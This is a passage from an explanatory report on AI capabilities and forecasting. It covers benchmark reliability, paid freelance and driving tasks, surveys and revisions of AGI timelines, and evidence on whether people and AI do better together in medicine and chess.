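Measured human times are also scarce for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) revised its method in January, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since an error as large as the usual difference between two people could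 raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. If METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, but testing that would require data METR hasn't released.

METR's tasks wouldn't be a fair sample of what people do at work even if their timing were perfect. A benchmark needs tasks with complete instructions and consistent scoring, whereas office work often includes finding out what the client wants or which of two contradictory documents is out of date. OpenAI's figures include more of this work, but they aren't a fair sample either, because researchers choose what to give the agents. As agents improve, people may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

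If the gap between benchmarks and real work stayed at 33 times, it would only delay the forecasts by about 20 months, since 33 times is about five doublings at one every four months. If the gap kept growing, real work might never catch up with the forecasts. Naam's evidence that it is growing covers only a few months at one company, OpenAI, which also changed its methods during that time.

### Paid freelance work

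The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, comes closer to measuring what an employer would want to know. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. AI agents got the same instructions and files, and an agent succeeded only if human judges decided that a reasonable client would have accepted its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

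When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, which was strikingly low compared with benchmark scores at the time. Some agents delivered damaged files or left out part of what the client had asked for. Those models are now a year old, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the figure can't show how much freelance work AI could do today. Many of the projects took people between half a day and several days, which is within METR's horizon for newer models. A large rise in the index would therefore be good evidence that progress on benchmarks carries over to paid work, because clients care about the whole result.

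The index also sets a high bar for usefulness. It counts a good model of a house with one misplaced staircase as a failure, though an architect might be glad to have it, since moving a staircase takes less time than drawing the house. This is the right rule for judging whether AI can replace the architect.

### Cars and robots

Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun replied that it was a strange superintelligence that still couldn't drive everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, 2026). He pointed out that developers of self-driving cars have billions of hours of training data, and added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

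One person objected that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and a learner driver does already know what a pedestrian is and that a parked car is unlikely to move suddenly. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours. If LeCun's "billions" of hours is right, cars have had at least ten thousand times as much driving data as a teenager has had experience of any kind. People still seem to learn physical skills from far less data, although hours of video from a car and hours of a child's life aren't directly comparable.

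Others replied, correctly, that self-driving cars already carry paying customers. LeCun was asking for "level 5", which means a car that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions a person could manage. Waymo's taxis are at level 4, so they need no driver but work only within limits the company sets. Within those limits they seem to be safer than people. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can't drive.

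For LeCun's argument, though, Waymo's limits matter a great deal, because he is asking how quickly a machine can adapt to something new.

Robots that work with their hands are further behind. In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in, though they didn't always succeed. This is similar to Wozniak's coffee test, and newer robots may do better. But a robot can't practise the way a mathematical model does, because each attempt takes real time and somebody has to reset the room afterwards. Simulations help with movements that physics describes well, but less with handling a wet sponge or an overfull drawer.

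LeCun's examples count against the claim that AI already exceeds people at nearly everything. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that AI can speed up AI research, which requires very little physical work. They also don't show that AI will take long to master physical skills, since self-driving cars seemed stalled for years before they began carrying passengers.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

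Some people think AI has already crossed the threshold. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both men's companies would also profit if customers believed them.

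The AGI Society, a research organisation, measured Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its best evidence is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This result is more relevant to generality than the Riemann proof, because the model had to work out the goal for itself. However, ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

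Astra did less well on tests closer to ordinary office work. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society finds that nobody has directly tested Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. It also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. An internal model more capable than Astra produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so the solution isn't evidence that Astra is general.

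Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue more carefully in *Nature* that people demand things of AI that they would never demand of each other, such as perfection or skill in every field. People still consider a physicist intelligent if she can't cook. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single silly mistake as proof that a model has no intelligence, but it supports a claim about intelligence more than one about work. An employer who wants to replace a project manager needs an AI that can manage the project, however intelligent it is in other ways.

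Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, settles on the term "jagged AGI" in One Useful Thing. His standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. He had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and gave it a variety of tasks. It turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console from a single prompt, although he knew of no public instructions for this.

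Mollick then asked Claude for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Claude considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public building projects before the bidding opened. It read the agendas of 201 local governments to make the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if his MBA students had written the plan. He stopped before the business had any customers, so the experiment tested how well AI can plan a business but not whether it can run one.

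The failures Mollick describes mostly concern taste. He asked Claude to rebuild a difficult literature course by the poet W. H. Auden. Claude's first version was accurate and joyless, and its second was a children's game with bells. A research paper Claude wrote on the cost of registering a company had a clever design but ran to 182 pages, because each round of criticism led to more analysis and Claude never cut anything. Mollick could fix many of these problems in minutes once he noticed them, but Claude hadn't noticed them. He admits he can't always tell whether the AI lacked taste or he had failed to say what he wanted.

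One person's early-access trials are weak evidence of how often AI succeeds, but they help show what kind of failure remains. In both these trials and METR's results, AI produced large amounts of competent work but was poor at judging which of it was worth having. Mowshowitz finds the same weakness in AI's prose, even after the late November releases.

AI is close to AGI by Mollick's standard. It plainly does not meet the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, because it cannot do jobs such as plumbing.

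### Results that would settle the dispute

The best test would change only how easy the work is to check. Researchers could collect pairs of tasks from the same workplace that take the same expert equally long. One task in each pair would have an automatic test, while the other would require colleagues to judge the result or wait to see how it turned out. The judges would rate work by both people and AI without knowing which was which. If each new model improved on both kinds of task, with progress on the harder-to-check tasks perhaps a year behind, AI's lead on checkable tasks would be spreading to the others. If models kept improving on the checkable tasks but stalled on the others for several generations, Williams's doubt would look right.

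METR could run a version of this now by mixing AI-designed evaluations with its staff's own proposals and counting how many of each it uses. If the 80% horizon on real tasks at OpenAI began to double every few months, as METR's benchmark horizon does, Naam's main objection would be much weaker. Another useful test would be to let an AI run Mollick's newsletter for a year with real customers and have an accountant check the profits.

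Answering LeCun would require a car that learns to drive in a new country after about as much practice as a visitor needs, or a robot that makes coffee in a hundred unfamiliar kitchens without help from a remote operator. AI could pass all the office tests and still fail these, in which case it would outdo people at most computer work while people kept a large share of the jobs that need hands.

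## What surveyed researchers and forecasters expect

Until somebody runs such tests, anyone judging how likely AI is to outdo people at nearly everything has to rely on forecasts. The predicted dates range from next year to the end of the century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on the longest-running survey of AI researchers. The respondents, who had all published at leading AI venues, answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a regular panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. AAAI (2025), a society of AI researchers, asked 475 people whether scaling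 up current approaches would lead to AGI. For the newest survey, the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

The AI Futures Project's staff publish their own forecasts rather than surveying others. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved these forecasts to much earlier dates. One of their milestones is the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would reach when it would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI.

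| Source | When asked | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Impacts** | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2042 |
| **AI Impacts** | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2098 |
| **AAAI** | Published March 2025 | Scaling up current AI approaches produces AGI | 76% call it unlikely or very unlikely |
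| **Forecasting Research Institute, experts** | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; median year 2050 if it happens |
| **Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters** | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; median year 2047 if it happens |
| **Cybernews, in Playtech** | 1–9 October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22.3% say it already does; 24.3% expect it within two years |
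| **Lifland and colleagues** | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher exists | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| **Lifland and colleagues** | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### How the question changes the answer

The dates of 2042 and 2050 are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts, whose respondents gave 2042, asked when machines could do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than workers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an easier milestone. Its AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and can cost up to five times as much as the person. Almost any machine that met the first standard would also meet the second. Yet the experts on the institute's panel gave 2050, even though they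 answered sixteen months after the AI Impacts respondents and had seen much better models. The difference probably comes from who answered or how the question was put.

Wording alone can move the date by decades. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions, and the gap between the dates for every task and every occupation was about 105 years in 2022, almost 70 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The answers are much closer at lower probabilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. The occupation wording seems to matter most when people think about how long the last and hardest jobs will take. Respondents who got the occupation wording had also just estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have drawn their attention to the difficult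 cases.

Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. Some respondents gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers tend to imply later dates. Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A 50% date calculated this way may not match anyone's own estimate. If half the researchers thought the chance by 2042 was 90% and the other half thought it was 10%, the average would be 50%.

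The trend is more informative than any single date. A question's wording may bias the answers, but the questions have stayed nearly identical since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Portfolio gives the dates for every task as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date for every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2098 in 2024.

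Comparisons with other surveys can hide this change. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* already gave a median date between 2040 and 2050, but they used a much looser definition of high-level machine intelligence, which covers most professions rather than every task.

### What the median year of 2050 means

The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. On the same condition, they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which become about 20% and 60% overall. The overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s. These overall figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

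Other forecasts are also conditional. AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and Lifland and colleagues assume that AI development is not deliberately and substantially slowed. Someone who expects governments to halt the largest training runs could accept their analysis and still think a superhuman AI researcher unlikely in 2027.

In addition, the panel's question is whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it will exist. An expert might be confident that AI will meet the definition but doubt that a panel will ever agree that it has. Few of today's panellists will still be there to vote in the 2090s.

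An earlier question to the same panel, LEAP, caused more confusion. Panellists estimated what share of them would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported these estimates as the chances of those scenarios. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal explains why the two quantities differ. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, the best guess at the share of people who will say tomorrow night that it rained is close to zero, because it will probably stay dry and nearly everyone will say so. After the criticism, the institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

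AAAI's 76% measures doubt that scaling up current AI approaches will produce AGI, not when respondents expect AGI to arrive. TechSpot presents it as growing scepticism about scaling, and the question covered all current AI approaches, not just language models. But a researcher can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon if they think somebody will find a better one. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said it already existed or would within five years. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents held both views.

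### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They used METR's figures for how much progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI, to calculate that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, published in August, had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%.

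They then extended recent trends in several ways. If AI's "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, keeps improving at its recent pace, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty. Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI handles gives late 2027.

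They also returned to their August model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the halfway date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining histories than in most of those they had first kept.

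This filtering is reasonable if the model is sound, but a model that assigned less than a 4% probability to what happened may be flawed, and the few histories that pass the filter may share the flaw. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw and reached no firm conclusion. Their methods also rely heavily on data from one company, so agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, the 1.7 figure is too high and the dates that depend on it are too early.

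The team has moved its dates both later and earlier. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team had delayed its forecasts for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace those engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

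Forecasters should update on new evidence, but a date that has moved this much in a year could easily move again. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the latest move is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also warns that people use "timelines" for different events, from the automation of AI research to the point when people can no longer change course.

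### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on defined tests. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

The institute's panel made a similar mistake in 2026. Its experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from an earlier round, had already suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

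Just before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in 2026, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for a solution around 2035. As recently as July, it had been for the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. When asked about a 40-day period, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a solution and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that its biggest mistake was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

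People can also overreact to a surprise like this. Within a week, the betting odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. (P versus NP asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.) Mowshowitz thinks the old odds were too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts came somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he found that his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low. Progress was unusually fast in those 18 months, so even a sensible forecast of average progress would look too cautious.

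Some forecasts of AI ability were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

Predictions of when AI would change jobs and enter everyday use have often been much too early. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled predictions as wrong, including Hinton's and one by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger collects the most publicized predictions, which probably fail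 more often than forecasts in general.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and that this makes the lack of economic disruption more puzzling. It is less puzzling given that much of a radiologist's job isn't reading scans and that hospitals adopt new technology slowly.

This mixed record makes it hard to correct a forecast like 2042. The record on mathematics and programming suggests the date is too late. But the forecast also covers physical work, where the robotaxi predictions were too early, and a single task that machines can't do better and more cheaply than people would delay the milestone.

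### Who answers, and what they gain

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal that AI Impacts uses to find researchers. Staff at these companies have seen unreleased models that the other respondents haven't, though many also own shares that would gain from optimism about AI.

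About 67% of AAAI's respondents worked in academia, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and academics have interests too. A professor whose career depends on a different approach has a reason to doubt that scaling up today's models will be enough. The doubt may still be right, but a survey with more company researchers might have produced a different figure. Cybernews had only 103 respondents, so even a random sample of that size would give its 22.3% figure a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

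The most alarming forecasts come from a small group of people who share much of their evidence. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely to be years away than months. Several of the forecasters who changed their dates in November were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement should count for less than if each had found separate evidence.

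80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds none especially reliable. All five had moved their estimates to earlier dates in recent years. The review concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but that the forecasts can neither establish nor rule it out.

Company leaders know the most about unreleased models, but they also have the most to gain from exciting investors. Some of their dates are also targets, which can motivate staff even if nobody is confident of meeting them. Altman has called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" and has said that OpenAI may fail to reach it. Todd suggests that a good rule over the past 18 months was to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. That rule might help in judging next year's product announcements, but it has not been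 tested on dates in the 2030s.

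## Whether people and AI do better together

Most forecasts are about when machines working alone will outdo people working alone. After that date, a person might still improve the results of a machine that is better at the task, just as a junior doctor can catch a consultant's mistake despite making more of them.

The relevant measure here is the team gain, the amount by which a person and an AI together beat the better of the two working alone. Many researchers measure only whether AI helps people, which is an easier test to pass. If a person gets 60% of cases right, an AI gets 90% and the two together get 80%, the AI has raised the person's accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the pair is still less accurate than the AI alone.

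### When a less accurate person helps

Suppose a nurse and an AI each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Both are unbiased, so neither guesses too high or too low on average. Let *sₕ* be the typical size of the nurse's error and *sₘ* the machine's. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss in the same direction and in proportion. If the hospital gives the nurse's estimate a weight of *w* and the machine's a weight of 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error (its average squared size) is

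*w*²*sₕ*² + (1 − *w*)²*sₘ*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r sₕsₘ*.

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

*w* = (*sₘ*² − *r sₕsₘ*) / (*sₕ*² + *sₘ*² − 2*r sₕsₘ*).

This weight is positive only if *r* is less than *sₘ*/*sₕ*. If the nurse is typically wrong by two days and the AI by one, her estimate should get positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5.

| Second opinion added to an AI with a typical error of 1 day | Correlation of errors | Best weight for the second opinion | Fall in error variance |
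|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse with a typical error of 2 days** | 0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| **The same nurse** | 0.25 | 0.125 | 6% |
| **The same nurse** | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| **Nurse as accurate as the AI** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5% |

The nurse who is as accurate as the AI adds less than one whose errors are twice as large but unrelated to the AI's. Different information is therefore worth more here than equal skill. A nurse who reads the same records as the AI will probably make many of the same mistakes. One who has talked to the family may know something that isn't in the records, such as that the patient lives alone up three flights of stairs.

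The gain from combining a person's estimate with an AI's shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI's typical error fell to half a day, adding the estimate of a nurse whose typical error is two days would reduce the error variance by only 6%, even if their errors were unrelated.

She also has to weight the two estimates correctly. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the two original estimates equally would make the error variance 25% higher than the AI's alone, and any weight above 0.4 for the nurse's estimate would make the result less accurate than the AI's.

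Many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a patient has a tumour, so the person's answer can't be averaged with the machine's. The person then helps only by knowing when to overrule the machine. Suppose they disagree on 100 cases, and the machine is right in 80 of them. Someone who overrules it in 20 of these cases at random will be right about four times and wrong about 16 times. To help, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

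### Results from hundreds of experiments

In experiments, people and AI working together have not, on average, done better than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that accuracy, error and quality can be compared on one scale. A negative value means that the team did worse than its better member.

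| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| **Deciding between set options** | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| **Creating something, such as a text or image** | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| **Person better than AI** | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| **AI better than person** | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64. The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but it clearly differs from the result for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can supply the idea for a text or picture while AI fills in the routine parts.

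Vaccaro and colleagues use two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time to show why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%, so the team did worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. They think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. It may also matter that people who score 55% at spotting fake reviews have hardly any information to add.

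People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the −0.54 measures how well people use advice from an AI that is better than they are at the task. The same people and AI might have done better under a different procedure. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to draw a conclusion. Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores also biases the comparison slightly against the team, because that partner may have scored higher partly by luck.

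Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that don't generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two did better alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced this gap to 0.20. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments.

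AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a model from another company agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. These checks are small. The update also leaves out work that hasn't passed peer review, so it probably provides little evidence about the newest models. Still, the same pattern has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of experiments, with quite different kinds of AI.

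### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is a better example of people and AI dividing the work. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

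Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the trial's three sets of results. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, since some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a woman's scheduled screenings.

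Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of ruling out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

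MASAI is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists, but it had no group with AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists improve on the AI's results. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Adding a radiologist to the AI thus seems to have increased the number of cancers found by about 6%, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, and finding more cancers may also mean more false alarms.

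Norwegian data give some idea of how often AI and radiologists miss different cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of one AI on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that had been caught at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening. The AI could therefore have drawn attention to many cancers that radiologists had missed, while radiologists had found a few that the AI rated lower. But the newer version improved only on cancers that radiologists already catch. More progress of this kind would leave radiologists with less to add, without helping the patients whose cancers both miss.

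### Doctors with language models

Screening is a narrow task that doctors repeat thousands of times. Language models can advise on almost any medical question, and doctors have found it harder to combine that advice with their own judgement. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

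A newer trial used a much stronger model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a preprint updated with results from April 2026, tested 101 American doctors on cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients: two using ordinary reference works, two using GPT-5.4 and two using any tool they liked. The doctors did better when they could use AI, but still scored lower than leading models did alone.

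The doctors often left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's advice in those conversations, so each had thought of things the other missed. However, GPT-5.4 or a newer model might produce better advice alone than GPT-5.4 gave in these short chats.

The scoring may also have favoured AI. Wu and colleagues used eight language models to list possible actions for each case, and specialists rated each action's benefit and harm. A doctor could get no credit for a good action that no model had listed. The doctors also saw only the written case that the AI saw, although a doctor who had met the patient might know much more. The trial is good evidence about how doctors use written advice, but it left out much of the information that doctors could have added to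 the AI's.

The data in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) show where a human-AI team loses its potential gain. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly about diagnosing and treating skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The paper's counts imply the following results.

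| Before the doctor saw the AI's answer | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 473 | 467 |
| **Only the AI right** | 171 | 110 |
| **Only the doctor right** | 48 | 31 |
| **Both wrong** | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | 736 | 608 |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but accepting every answer from the AI would have raised it to 87.5%. Someone who always knew whether to believe the doctor or the AI would have reached 94%. The doctors rightly kept their own answer 31 times when the AI was wrong, but they failed to adopt 61 correct answers from the AI.

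Citations made doctors more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, doctors who saw no support for the AI in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in 8 of 23. The study used an older model, Llama 4 Scout. All the doctors answered alone first, so the study can't show how they would have done if they had seen the AI's answer from the start.

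Trials with real patients are still rare. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues found only ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 that met their criteria. Some of these studies also tested AI alone, and people working with AI did not always do better than it did.

### Chess after the centaurs

Chess once seemed to show that people and machines do better together. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and computers, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best players and the best programs, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024). The players said they had learned where they were better than their program, even though it was stronger overall. Former world champion Garry Kasparov claimed in 2010 that even a weak player with a machine and a good working method could beat a strong computer playing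 alone (quoted in *Effective Generative AI*, 2024).

At that time, people contributed long-term plans while chess programs calculated tactics. As the programs improved, they needed less of this help. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, concludes that human help that is useful at one stage of technology can become redundant or even harmful at the next. It adds that people may find a new role, such as directing several programs at once.

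Correspondence chess shows what happened when nearly everyone had a strong program. Players may use computers freely and take days or weeks over a move, according to The Spectator. Before programs were strong, the best players won by large margins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that its author won a North American tournament as late as 1996 with nine more wins than losses. In the 34th World Championship final, which began in December 2024, 54% of the games had finished by the time of Tani's (2026) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, and all of them were drawn.

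These draws suggest that the players add little, since we would expect at least some of them to win if they still had much to add. The draws don't prove that the players add nothing, because a draw is likely when both sides play almost perfectly, and human insight can't improve on perfect play. A direct test would enter some programs without human partners and see whether they did worse.

Chess is also unusual because both partners can see the whole board, so the person has no extra information to contribute. Grandmasters can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but this brings their judgement closer to the machine's without giving them anything to add to it. A doctor who examines a patient, or a manager who knows why two colleagues don't speak, may have information that the machine lacks. Chess therefore suggests that people may add little on tasks where they and the AI have the same facts,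 but it is weaker evidence about other tasks.

### A second machine instead of a person

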